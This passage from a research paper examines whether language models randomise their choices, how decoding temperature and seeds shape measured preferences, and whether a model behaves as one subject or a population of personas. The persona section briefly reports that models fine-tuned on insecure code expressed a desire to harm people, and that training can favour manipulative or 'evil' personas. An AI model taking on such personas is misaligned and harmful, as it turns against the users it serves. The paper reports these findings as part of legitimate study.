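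The game is weaker evidence that a model cannot randomise than the stated-probability task is. A player who expects the opponent to play the equilibrium loses nothing by picking a single action, so a model that works out the equilibrium and then picks a single action has not necessarily made an error. It does worse when the opponent can learn the patterns in its choices. An opponent who had studied half of a model's answers could have earned 16 to 56 percent more against the other half than the equilibrium payoff.

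### Randomising with past choices in view

People who try to act randomly often keep track of what they have already done. Foster let the models do the same by having them make ten choices in a row at a fixed π, with their earlier choices listed in the prompt. At π = 1/2, five of the six models chose the named letter 49 to 55 percent of the time. But they did this by switching letters from one choice to the next 80 to 99 percent of the time, so anyone who saw one choice could usually predict the following one.

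All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent choices would produce that split in only about 12. At π = 1/3, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen did so in 41, when independent choices would again give about 12. Both models were keeping their counts close to the requested proportions rather than choosing each letter independently. At unequal probabilities, Nemotron and the three commercial models chose the likelier letter almost every time, so their counts did not match the requested proportions.

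Asking for several answers in one reply has a similar effect. When Yang and Zhang asked for two answers, each with a 49 percent chance of being "1", the first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". When they asked for ten at 15 percent, most models usually gave exactly one "1", and the replies varied too little. Gu and colleagues found that some long lists of random digits repeated themselves every ten digits.

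Such samples can have overall shares very close to the target. Real random samples miss their targets by a predictable amount, so a match that is consistently too close suggests that the model is filling a quota rather than making independent choices. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that some models' samples matched the target more closely than a true random sampler's did, and treats this as a strength. To check for a quota, a researcher can compare the variance of the counts across sequences with the variance that independent choices would produce.

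### Adding a random-number tool

The models did much better when Foster gave them a tool for requesting a random number between 0 and 1. The tool supplied only the number, so the models had to decide whether to use it and how to turn it into a choice. In the stated-probability task, all six models used the tool in at least 99 percent of their decisions. They nearly always applied a correct rule, such as choosing the named letter if the number was below π.

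| Model | Mean error without tool (points) | Mean error with tool (points) | Decisions using the tool in the game, k = 4 and 8 | Row slope without tool | Row slope with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 99% | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 62% | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 0.36 | 0.35 |
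| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | 0.34 | 0.02 |

The two error columns refer to the stated probabilities. Even a perfect randomiser would show an error of about 2.5 points at the commercial models' sample sizes and 1.3 points at the open-weight models' larger ones, so the remaining errors are roughly what chance alone would produce.

The game columns show that a model able to randomise may not choose to. Gemma requested a number in 98 percent of its games at k = 2, where the prizes favoured neither action, but in only 7 percent at higher values of k, and its slope hardly changed. Nemotron used the tool regularly but often mixed its actions in the wrong proportions. For example, as Column at k = 8, it chose Left 31 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent.

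A tool can also fail for technical reasons. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code. The code correctly called a random-number function, but each call gave the same results, probably because the system reused the same seed. The problem went away when a model followed an instruction to use the current time as the seed. Putting a fresh random number in the prompt also worked, and Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters could convert it into a random digit or a draw from a bell curve.

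### Randomising without a tool

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, reduced the need for a tool by prompting the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from the string. Many models add up the numerical codes of the characters, divide the sum by the number of options and use the remainder to select one.

This works because combining many slightly biased characters gives a nearly unbiased result. Suppose, as an illustration, that each character has an odd code with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that the sum of n codes is even is then

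½ + ½(1 − 2 × 0.7)^n.

This is 30 percent for one character and 49.5 percent for five. The decoder still makes the random draws, and the model determines how they become a choice.

When asked for 30 percent heads and 70 percent tails under an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o chose tails every time. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of distance from the target, was 0.117. The string prompt reduced this to 0.010, compared with 0.002 for a real random-number generator at the same sample size. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the string prompt reduced the divergence from 0.070 to 0.0015. Using the same method, DeepSeek-R1 also scored about even at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns, with an average near zero.

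The result for GPT-4o is particularly useful because Jang and colleagues used the same model and concluded that step-by-step procedures could not solve the problem. Their procedures relied on a random number that the model made up, whereas a long string spreads the randomness over many tokens. The claim that models cannot sample is therefore too strong in general, though it describes how they behave when nobody suggests a method.

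With the string prompt, models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong, and a model that uses only the first character of its string inherits that character's bias. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that repeated patterns in the strings also distort the results, and proposes comparing two strings instead of using one.

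Training can change the probabilities themselves. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models on requests for one random number from a named distribution. One version taught the model the correct probability of each next token, and the other trained it to imitate many sampled answers. Both reduced the error by a median factor of two to four, including on families of distributions that were not in the training data, and did better than the string prompt. However, many of the models became worse at arithmetic problems.

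Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding a whole batch of answers for matching the target does not work with their training algorithm, because it compares answers within a batch and they would all get the same reward. They instead reward each answer x by

2 × (target probability of x − share of x among the other answers in the batch).

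If heads should come up 30 percent of the time, an answer of heads gets a reward of 0.4 when heads makes up only 10 percent of the other answers, and a penalty of 0.4 when it makes up 50 percent. Training a small Qwen model this way reduced its probability of heads from 68 percent to 4 percent in a test with a coin that had a 0.5 percent chance of heads, so heads was still eight times too likely.

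## Is the randomness of decoding part of the agent's own choice rule?

The randomness of decoding is part of how a deployed system chooses, but it is not necessarily part of what the model prefers. Choice frequencies cannot show whether decoding belongs to the agent, because the same frequencies fit several accounts of where the randomness comes from. With one-token answers, a researcher can often avoid the issue by relying on results that hold at every temperature. This is harder with a reasoning model, because the random draws also affect which arguments it writes before answering.

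One view is that the agent is the network together with its sampler. Other views are that its preferences lie in the logits alone, that the probabilities should be treated as beliefs, or that only randomness the agent selects for itself counts as part of its choice rule.

### The network together with its sampler

A network only computes scores (logits), and a decoding procedure has to turn them into an answer. On the whole-system view, that procedure is therefore part of the agent, and shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent for x, y and z are the agent's choice rule. This fits how people use these systems, since someone who delegates a purchase gets the brand the system picked and never sees the logits.

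The sampler is hard to count as part of the agent because someone else can change it. Hydari and Iqbal treat temperature, truncation and the random draws as a layer separate from the network's computation. If that layer belongs to the agent, a user who changes one setting replaces the agent with another, and a single network has as many choice rules as there are settings.

This objection is weaker when the user cannot set the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) requested greedy decoding from every model it tested, but 33 of them rejected or ignored the temperature setting, and a further 25 did not accept a random seed. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, used a hosted client that exposes neither setting. Its main model returned a different score on about two thirds of repeated identical calls. The study estimated the hidden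 temperature by repeating part of the test at six known temperatures and recording how often the scores matched. The hosted models behaved as if they were sampling at a temperature between 0.5 and 0.9, assuming that temperature affects different model families in similar ways. The provider of such a product chose its temperature just as it chose its training data, so a customer has little reason to count only one of them as part of the agent.

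### Preferences in the logits

Buchanan and Foster place the agent's preferences in the logits and call what temperature adds "only the decoding noise". They reason that the network computes the same logits for a prompt whatever the temperature, so anything that changes with temperature is not part of the agent's preferences. When they estimate risk aversion from logit gaps, the decoding temperature affects neither the estimate nor its precision.

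But the division between logits and temperature is partly a convention, as the earlier discussion of κ and T showed. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) similarly redescribes a model at one temperature as a model at temperature 1 with a different level of confidence. Halving the temperature has the same effect on a single draw as doubling every logit, so it is hard to see why doubling the logits should mean stronger preferences if halving the temperature only means less noise. Someone who leaves the sampler out of the agent can therefore still use the order of the logits and the relative effects of different attributes, but has no good reason to treat the size of a gap between logits as a measure of the strength of the model's preference.

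### Probabilities as beliefs

Sun and Zhang, who call the probabilities "model belief", suggest that the probability of Pampers could be the model's estimate of the brand's market share, perhaps derived from consumer data in its training text. This reading fits the fact that developers first train language models to predict text. A forecaster who gives rain a 60 percent chance is not expressing a preference for rain. Likewise, a model might give Pampers 60 percent because it predicts that 60 percent of shoppers will buy them. A Luce or satisficing model fitted to its answers would then describe the shoppers' predicted choices instead of the language model's own preferences.

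*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) raises a problem for this view. A belief is about a proposition, which can be true or false, but output probabilities apply to tokens. A probability of 0.6 for the token "Pampers" might reflect a belief that most shoppers buy Pampers, that Pampers are better value, or merely that "Pampers" is the next word. The paper concludes that counting repeated answers may be a reliable way to measure a model's confidence under certain conditions, but that no known mechanism guarantees that the counts will reflect it. Post-training weakens the belief reading further because it rewards good answers, which need not be the most likely continuations of a text.

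### Randomness that the agent selects

Theories of deliberate randomisation set a stricter standard, under which the agent chooses its own choice probabilities. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that considers every possible mixture of the lotteries on a menu and picks the one whose overall distribution of prizes it likes best.

Such an agent randomises because two options can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Suppose that lottery a scores 3 for security and 1 for potential gain, while lottery b scores 1 and 3. The agent averages each score over the mixture and multiplies the two averages. (The paper mentions products of this kind as an example. These numbers are illustrative, as are any others in the rest of this section without a named source.) Either lottery alone is worth 3, but an even mixture is worth 2 × 2 = 4. A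 third lottery, c, scores 1.9 on both counts. When all three are available, the agent still mixes a and b evenly and gives c no share. When b is missing, the best mixture gives only 19 percent to a and the rest to c. Adding b therefore raises the share of a from 19 to 50 percent, which violates regularity.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that any agent of this kind must violate regularity on some menus, unless it randomises only when it is indifferent. Truncation and menu-dependent attention can also cause violations, so a violation alone does not identify such an agent. The theory also implies that adding a plainly inferior option should change nothing, because such an option is never part of the best mixture. An agent that cared only about return and risk would leave the inferior portfolios that Buchanan and Foster added to their menus out of its mixture, so deliberate mixing is a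 poor explanation for the shifts in odds that followed.

In another model that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues discuss, the agent likes randomising for its own sake. It picks the probabilities p(a) that maximise

sum of [p(a)·u(a) − c(p(a))] over all options a,

where u(a) is utility and c is a strictly convex function that makes an even spread of probabilities more attractive. This model always satisfies regularity. If c(p) = T·p·ln p, the solution is the softmax at temperature T. We could therefore describe every one-token answer as deliberate randomisation by an agent whose taste for variety has strength T. This is a strained description of a language model, because the user would be setting the agent's taste. But it produces exactly the same frequencies as a noisy maximiser, so evidence that the randomness is deliberate has to come from elsewhere.

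### Do people randomise deliberately?

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) looked for such evidence in people by having 80 undergraduates choose between pairs of lotteries. In the first part, ten questions each came up four times over 40 rounds, with other questions in between and no warning that they would repeat. On one of the four occasions, subjects could pay one token, worth five cents, to let a simulated coin decide. In a later part, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, and subjects knew this in advance. Only one randomly selected round from these two parts counted for payment, so varying the answers could not spread the risk over several payments.

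When the same question came up three times in a row, 71 percent of subjects changed their answer to at least one question, compared with 90 percent when the repetitions were far apart. If choices varied because people's moods or information change, the variation should have disappeared when the repetitions were consecutive. Nearly all of it came from questions with no obvious winner. In one such question, one lottery paid 38 tokens with a probability of three quarters and 77 otherwise, and the other paid 16 or 94 with equal probability.

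In a questionnaire afterwards, 79 percent of the subjects who had varied their consecutive answers said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that the behaviour of 61 percent of subjects fitted only deliberate randomisation. Their conclusion assumes that a person's utility stays fixed during consecutive repetitions. If utility can change between repetitions, random utility could explain the varied answers, but not why 29 percent of subjects paid for the coin at least once.

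Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* that noisy mental computation explains most of this inconsistency. If the brain computes values imprecisely, people should be least consistent when two options are nearly equally good. The earlier experiment could not separate this effect from the difficulty of the question, because its hard questions had small differences in utility and its easy ones had large differences, with none in between. The new study tested 37 pairs of lotteries, 30 with intermediate differences, and found that the difference in utility predicted inconsistency well.

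Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also let people explicitly choose a mixture of two lotteries. The mixtures they chose did not match how often they picked each lottery in repeated choices. In another experiment, 221 participants took a costly coin toss only 4.5 percent of the time it was available, and 165 of them never took it. The researchers accept that some people like to randomise when offered the option, but reject this as the explanation for ordinary inconsistency.

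This is a serious objection to counting only deliberate randomness as part of a choice rule, because that standard would exclude much of the human data economists built these models for. The standard suits claims about mixed strategies better. A language model usually fails to carry out a stated mixture without a source of random numbers (see the previous section).

### Does human choice noise face the same objection?

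A model does not choose its temperature, just as a person does not choose how noisy their neurons are. If this lack of control meant that the randomness was not part of the agent, most of the noise in human choice would not be part of the person either. Economists also disagree about whether human randomness belongs to a person's preferences. In random utility models, preferences vary randomly, while in error models, people have a stable ranking that they sometimes fail to follow.

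The analogy between a model's sampler and a person's neural noise fails because an outsider can control the model's noise precisely. An experimenter can tire or distract a person, but cannot halve the noise in their choices and leave everything else the same. In one experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a "tax" halved every payoff, and participants left the decision to a free coin toss more often. In a logit model, shrinking the differences in utility has the same effect as raising the temperature. But the tax also changed what people were choosing between, whereas changing a model's temperature leaves the question and the options unchanged. The case for excluding the sampler from a model is therefore stronger than the case for excluding neural noise from a person, at least when the user controls the temperature.

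### A user halves the temperature

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of x from 60 to about 78 percent. On the logit view, the preferences are the same and the choices are less noisy. On the whole-system view, the agent has a new choice rule, so researchers have to report the decoding settings along with the model's name.

The belief view depends on what the belief is about. The network still gives x a probability of 60 percent, which could be a good estimate of a market share but is no longer a good forecast of the model's own answers, because the model now chooses x 78 percent of the time.

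Deliberate randomisation should be less sensitive to temperature if its randomness comes from outside the decoder. A model that requests a random number and chooses x when the number is below 0.6 should choose x about 60 percent of the time at either temperature. Researchers could use this as a test, but it would not work for a model that calculates its choice from a string it has written, because a lower temperature also makes the string less random.

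A change in temperature should not count as a change of strategy, as the game in *Do Language Models Mix?* illustrates. Higher temperatures pushed the models' immediate answers towards an even split. In equilibrium, the Row player chooses evenly, but Column does not when Row's prize multiplier is 4 or 8. Raising the temperature can therefore make a model look more strategic as Row and less strategic as Column without changing its logits.

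### A fixed seed makes every answer repeatable

The decoder's random numbers come from an algorithm that starts from a number called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal explain that an answer is a draw from a distribution unless someone fixes the state of this algorithm. If the network, prompt, settings and numerical environment are fixed too, the answer is a deterministic function of its inputs.

Suppose the decoder picks x when its random number is below 0.6, y when it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and z when it is higher. If all 100 conversations use the same seed and it produces 0.95, the model answers z every time, although z has a probability of only 10 percent. A researcher could get any of the three answers every time by choosing the seed, so perfect repeatability is not evidence of a strong preference.

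The seed doesn't change the network's logits or probabilities, so this case poses no problem for the logit and belief views. A defender of the whole-system view can say that the choice rule is the complete mapping from random numbers to options, and that 100 runs with one seed are a single observation repeated 100 times. Researchers treat computer simulations this way, and it seems right. But then the network and sampler produce the 60, 30 and 10 percent split only if something else supplies fresh seeds.

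A fixed seed can also make a choice that was meant to be random come out the same every time, which is probably why the Gemini models' random-number code kept returning the same results. Nobody knows whether human choices would repeat in this way, because we cannot replay a person's brain state.

### A model reasons at length and then answers with near certainty

Now suppose that a model writes a long reasoning trace, after which one answer has a probability close to 1. That answer is x after 60 percent of the traces, y after 30 percent and z after 10 percent. Almost all the variation in the model's choices then comes from the trace.

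This case is difficult for the logit view because the final logits strongly favour x in some runs and y in others, so they don't give a single utility for x. The belief view has a similar problem, because the probabilities at the deciding token depend on the text before it. A model that has just argued for x will give x a high probability, but this may only be a prediction of how its own text continues. The average probability of x over many runs still equals the choice share, though no single run contains a belief of 60 percent.

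The model has not necessarily chosen the mixture, either. In every matching pennies reply by Gemma and Qwen that Foster read, the model calculated the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. When Gemma played as Row with a multiplier of 4 or 8, it chose Top in all 40 replies for 65 of the 72 prompt versions.

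The whole-system view is most convincing here. A person who thinks about price on Monday and quality on Tuesday may choose differently, and we would normally regard both choices as the person's own. Likewise, if a model's traces contain different arguments and its answers follow from them, it would be strange to dismiss their variation as outside noise.

However, Hydari and Iqbal warn that different traces do not show that the network explored different lines of reasoning internally. The differences may only reflect token sampling over a longer text. One early word could change the answer without changing which argument the model would rate higher. A researcher could check this by showing the model two of its own traces that led to different answers and asking which is more convincing. If it nearly always chose the argument for x, the runs that ended in y would look more like accidents of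 sampling.

### What survives a change of temperature

For one-token answers without truncation, changing the temperature multiplies all the log odds by the same factor. Some results are therefore the same at every temperature:

| Result | After halving the temperature |
|---|---|
| Which of two options the model chooses more often, for a given prompt | Same |
| Ratio of two utility coefficients, such as risk aversion β | Same |
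| Whether the odds between two options stay exactly constant when a third joins | Same |
| Size of a shift in log odds | Doubles |
| Choice shares | More unequal |
| Whether random utility fits | Can change |
| Which options never appear in a sample | Can change |
| A satisficing threshold inferred from those options | Can move |

Of the six diagnostics that Buchanan and Foster use, monotonicity, transitivity and continuity are unaffected by temperature because they depend only on the signs of logit gaps. Temperature does change the scores for completeness, reflexivity and IIA. For example, Gemma 4 had an IIA score of 0.122 at temperature 1. If that score came from one typical menu, it would be about 0.41 at temperature 2, and the model would look more consistent only because its choices had become noisier.

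The tests that Wasson and colleagues applied to moral choices also differ in whether they depend on temperature. The majority test, which requires one ranking to agree with the majority choice in every pair, does not. The 90 percent test does, because it requires the ranking to agree with at least 90 percent of all choices, and halving the temperature raises an option's 75 percent share of the choices in a pair to 90 percent. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the majority test in 9 of 12 sets and the 90 percent test in none, while GPT-5.2 passed the majority test in 10 and the 90 percent test in 6. Part of this difference could come from the scale of the logits rather than from how well each model ranks moral principles.

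Changing the temperature can also change the result of a random utility test. Suppose a model picks x over y 70 percent of the time, y over z 70 percent, and x over z 55 percent. The sum in the triangle inequality is 0.70 + 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.85, which is below the limit of 1, so random utility fits. At half the temperature, the shares are about 84, 84 and 60 percent, and the sum is 1.09. Random utility then fails, although the logits and the ranking are the same.

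Inferences from an option's absence are especially unreliable. With the weights of 6, 3 and 1 for x, y and z, the chance that z never appears in 100 draws is close to zero at temperature 1, about 11 percent at 0.5 and 93 percent at 0.25. A threshold inferred from z's absence would therefore depend on the temperature.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports the same kind of change in models' choices of travel destinations. The temperature ranged from 0.1 to 1 in six settings, each pairing one of three airports with one of two personas. As the temperature rose, the combined share of the top five destinations fell and the spread of choices increased in all six settings. The number of different destinations also rose in most of them.

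### Why a reasoning trace weakens this protection

When the model writes a trace before choosing, the temperature can change even which option it chooses most often, as in the earlier example with two traces. Suppose that a trace begins with "price" 40 percent of the time, "quality" 30 percent and "durability" 30 percent at temperature 1. Traces that begin with "price" almost certainly lead to x, and the others almost certainly lead to y. The model then chooses x about 40 percent of the time. If only the first word is uncertain, x's share rises to 47 percent at temperature 0.5, 61 percent at 0.25, and 100 percent under greedy decoding.

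Temperature can change the choice shares even when the trace makes the final answer nearly certain. Halving the temperature for the answer alone would raise its probability from 99 to 99.99 percent, which would hardly affect the shares. The reversal comes from the first word of the trace. With an open-weight model, a researcher could set separate temperatures for the trace and the answer to find out which temperature the shares depend on.

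For the same reason, ratios of utility coefficients are no longer independent of temperature. Some of a model's traces might emphasise return and others safety, with a different β for each kind. Changing the temperature changes the proportions of the two kinds, so the β that a researcher fits to all the answers can change too.

Pooling answers over several wordings can cause a similar reversal even when the model does not reason. Suppose one wording gives odds of 20 to 1 for x at temperature 1, and two others each give odds of 3 to 1 for y. The pooled share of x is 48 percent at temperature 1 and 52 percent at temperature 2, so the pooled favourite changes from y to x even though the favourite for each wording stays the same.

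Response length matters as well as temperature. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values that models seemed to prefer in short answers with those in long responses containing many arguments. Agreement between the two depended significantly on the number of arguments. A preference measured from immediate answers may therefore not hold when the same model reasons. Researchers who study a reasoning model should collect answers at two or more temperatures and check that the ranking of the options stays the same before they attribute even that ranking to the model in general.

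## Is one model one subject or a population of personas?

Choice frequencies alone cannot show whether a model is one subject or a population of personas, because either could produce the same frequencies. Models clearly express different preferences when prompted to play different characters. There is much less evidence that their preferences change between conversations when the prompt stays the same. A thousand answers to one prompt therefore give a precise estimate of one model's choice probabilities, but they provide less information than answers from 1,000 people.

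### Same frequencies, different choosers

Suppose that one question offers A or B and another offers C or D. A single subject might answer both by flipping a fair coin each time. Alternatively, half of a population might always choose A and C, and the other half B and D. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are illustrative.) If a researcher asks each question in a separate conversation, every option gets 50 percent in both cases. The cases differ only in which answers go together:

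| | A and C | A and D | B and C | B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subject, independent coin flips | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Half choose A and C, half B and D | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Half choose A and D, half B and C | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

More menus do not necessarily help. Suppose that A and B always beat C and D. Four options allow eleven menus of two or more options, and all three rows of the table predict the same shares for each. A and B split the choices when both are available. If only one of them is available, it is always chosen, and if neither is, C and D split the choices. Even with unlimited samples from every menu, a researcher could not tell whether those who prefer A to B also tend to prefer C to D.

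If both questions are asked in one conversation, the coin flipper combines A with C 25 percent of the time, and the population in the second row does so 50 percent of the time. But the model sees its first answer before it gives the second. If it picked A or B by chance and then picked whichever of C and D seemed to go with it, A and C could also occur together half the time. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that earlier answers push a model towards coherence, so its later consistency may come from the conversation rather than from an underlying trait. Earlier answers can also make a model less consistent, as when models that could see their past choices kept switching between letters.

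With people, a researcher could separate these explanations by assigning the first answer at random. Someone who prefers C to D should still prefer C after being made to write B. This does not work for a language model that answers in single tokens. The next token depends only on the text so far, so an A has the same effect on later answers whether the model drew it or the researcher typed it. Before the first draw, the network is in the same state in every conversation with the same prompt, apart from small numerical variation, so nothing marks a conversation as an "A and C" conversation until a token is drawn.

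A persona that varies between identical prompts therefore has to enter through text that the model has already written, such as its opening words or its reasoning trace. This suggests a better test. The researcher lets the model write an opening, makes several copies of the conversation, and asks about A and B in some copies and about C and D in others. The copies share the opening, but none contains an answer from another. If p is the share of A after a given opening and q is the share of C, the chance that two copies of the same opening give A and C is

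average of p × average of q + covariance of p and q across openings.

If the openings make no difference, the covariance is zero and the result is 25 percent. If half of them always lead to A and C and the rest to B and D, the covariance is 0.25 and the result is 50 percent. A positive covariance would show that the opening affects both preferences, but it would not prove that a persona is responsible, since an opening that mentioned price could also shift both choices.

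### What the choice models can and cannot say

Random utility, as explained earlier, fits one changeable subject and a mixed population equally well. Even a perfect fit to the Luce rule is compatible with a population. Weights of 6, 3 and 1 for x, y and z give the same shares in every menu as this group of people, none of whom ever changes a choice:

| Ranking | xyz | xzy | yxz | yzx | zxy | zyx |
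|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 45% | 15% | 26% | 4% | 7% | 3% |

Satisficing has the same ambiguity when the search distribution does not depend on the menu, because the choices could also come from a group of agents who each search in their own fixed order.

A population can also look irrational when its members are not. Suppose that three equally common personas rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst:

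| Persona | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | B | A |
| BCA | B | B | C |
| CAB | A | C | C |
| Pooled choice | A, 67% | B, 67% | C, 67% |

In the pooled data, most choices favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. No Luce rule allows this cycle, because its odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A must beat C by four to one and get 80 percent of the choices between them, but here it gets 33 percent. Random utility fits perfectly because the population is itself a mixture of rankings. A single subject who drew one of the three rankings at random for each choice would produce the same cycle.

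Buchanan and Foster treat transitivity as one of the conditions for interpreting a model's choices as stable preferences. This population would fail that condition even though every persona in it is transitive. The high transitivity scores in their study do not rule out a population of personas, because majority choices form a cycle only when the personas' disagreement is fairly balanced. If the persona with the ranking ABC had a share of 60 percent and the other two had 20 percent each, A would beat B and B would beat C by 80 to 20, and A would beat C by 60 to 40, so the majorities would form an ordinary ranking.

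Both models in the watch experiment failed the random utility test, which is more informative than passing. Failure rules out every fixed mixture of stable rankings, but not a population whose composition changes with the menu.

Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, describe a model's behaviour in a way that allows this. The task and prompt first determine how likely each hidden persona state is, and the state then shapes the output. With a list of separate personas in place of the paper's continuous state, the formula is

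P(output, given the prompt) = sum over personas of P(persona, given the prompt) × P(output, given the persona and the prompt).

The menu is part of the prompt, so adding an option can change the probability of each persona. Suppose a thrifty persona ranks a cheap watch above a sports watch and a luxury watch, while an enthusiast ranks the sports watch first. When the menu lists only the cheap and sports watches, the thrifty persona appears in 60 percent of conversations and the enthusiast in 40 percent. Adding the luxury watch raises the enthusiast's share to 70 percent. The sports watch is then chosen 70 percent of the time instead of 40, which violates regularity even though neither persona has changed its ranking.

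Without some limit on how the mixture of personas can change, this explanation fits any data. For any menu, one can assume that each option has a persona who likes it best, and that each persona's share of the mixture equals how often its favourite option is chosen. The explanation becomes testable only if researchers can identify the persona from something other than the choice itself, such as the reasoning trace or the activity inside the network.

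### Where a model's personas come from

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, because predicting human text requires learning what kind of person is writing. Post-training then favours and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant.

In the formal version of the persona selection model, pre-training gives the network a probability distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful and some rude or manipulative. Each post-training example makes the characters who would have given that answer more probable and the others less so. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt and the random draws during a conversation can both affect which version of the Assistant appears. The account does not assume that the Assistant is one coherent character in all contexts. It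 therefore allows the persona to vary between runs of the same prompt, but does not predict how much.

Most of the behavioural evidence comes from changing a model's training. Models trained on insecure code have expressed a desire to harm people, and a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Marks and colleagues explain that such training makes the network favour characters who would plausibly show both the trained behaviour and the new one.

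A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the persona selection model objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed harmless would also have seemed to confirm the theory. A co-author replied that the experiment's code had vulnerabilities inserted for no apparent reason, and that old bird names clearly suggest an older speaker. The commenter admitted that the bird example was harder to explain away, but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance. That is reasonable, and the theory would be more useful for choice experiments if it predicted which menus bring out which personas.

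One experiment in the post bears on whose preferences a model's choices reveal. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads meant answering a question about dice, which the model tends to choose, and tails meant planning a mass poisoning, which it tends to avoid. The model had to continue the message as the user, not as the Assistant. It continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The preference appeared across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, whereas the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had apparently changed what the network predicted for the user's coin as well as what it wrote as the Assistant, so the preferences were not confined to the Assistant persona.

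Marks and colleagues describe several views of what lies behind the Assistant, which differ on who is choosing. On one view, the network is an agent with its own goals that only plays the Assistant, which would make it one subject with many personas. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system without goals, and only the characters it runs have preferences. On an intermediate view, a simple routing mechanism selects which character to run, so it would be natural for the mixture of personas to change with the menu. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's traits explain.

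### Personas in the network's activations

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for personas in activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They used three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and 275 characters, such as a consultant, a gamer, a ghost and a hive. Each model answered the same 240 questions under five prompts for each character, which produced 1,200 responses per character. The researchers kept the responses that another language model judged to be in character and averaged their activations to give each character a position in what they call persona space.

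Relatively few dimensions, between 4 and 19 depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variation among the characters. The most important dimension ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants, and was very similar in all three models. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme characters, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the professional end. On the next nine dimensions it was much nearer the middle, at least 0.27 from either end.

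A model's position can also change during a conversation. Requests for coding help and practical instructions kept the models close to the Assistant end, while emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the models' own processes pushed them away from it. A model might therefore show different preferences in a long conversation about a personal crisis than when choosing from a menu of investment portfolios.

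These results do not show how much a persona varies when the prompt is fixed. The default position is an average over many responses, and tightly clustered responses could have the same average as widely scattered ones. A researcher could measure the variation by sampling several hundred reasoned answers to one menu and recording each answer's position on the axis, then check whether answers further from the Assistant end favour different options.

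### One network with several sets of preferences

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) connected personas to choices in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to do, with pairs drawn from a pool of 6,000 tasks, and estimated a utility for each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from a weighted sum of the model's activations. On tasks outside the training set, the predictions correlated with the estimated utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

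The researchers then used prompts to give the models other personas. An evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the default Assistant's, so their tastes were slightly opposed. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant likes, its predictions should have had a similar negative correlation with the evil persona's utilities. But when the probe was given the evil persona's activations, the correlation was +0.243, a weak positive relationship that accounts for about 6 percent of the variance. For every pair among the seven personas tested, a probe trained on one predicted the other's utilities better than the similarity of their tastes would suggest.

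Changing the activations also changed the choices. The researchers added the direction that the Assistant's probe had identified to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Swapping which task got the addition and which got the subtraction moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5 to about 95 percent on average under six persona prompts.

The personas therefore seem to share part of the mechanism that represents how good an option is, although they rank the options differently. This fits neither a single person with one set of tastes nor a group of separate people, since adjusting one person's brain would not change what the others chose. Gilg and colleagues found no clear set of preferences that all the personas were drawn towards. This is some evidence against a single agent underlying all the personas, but a linear probe could have missed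 one.

### When the prompt stays the same

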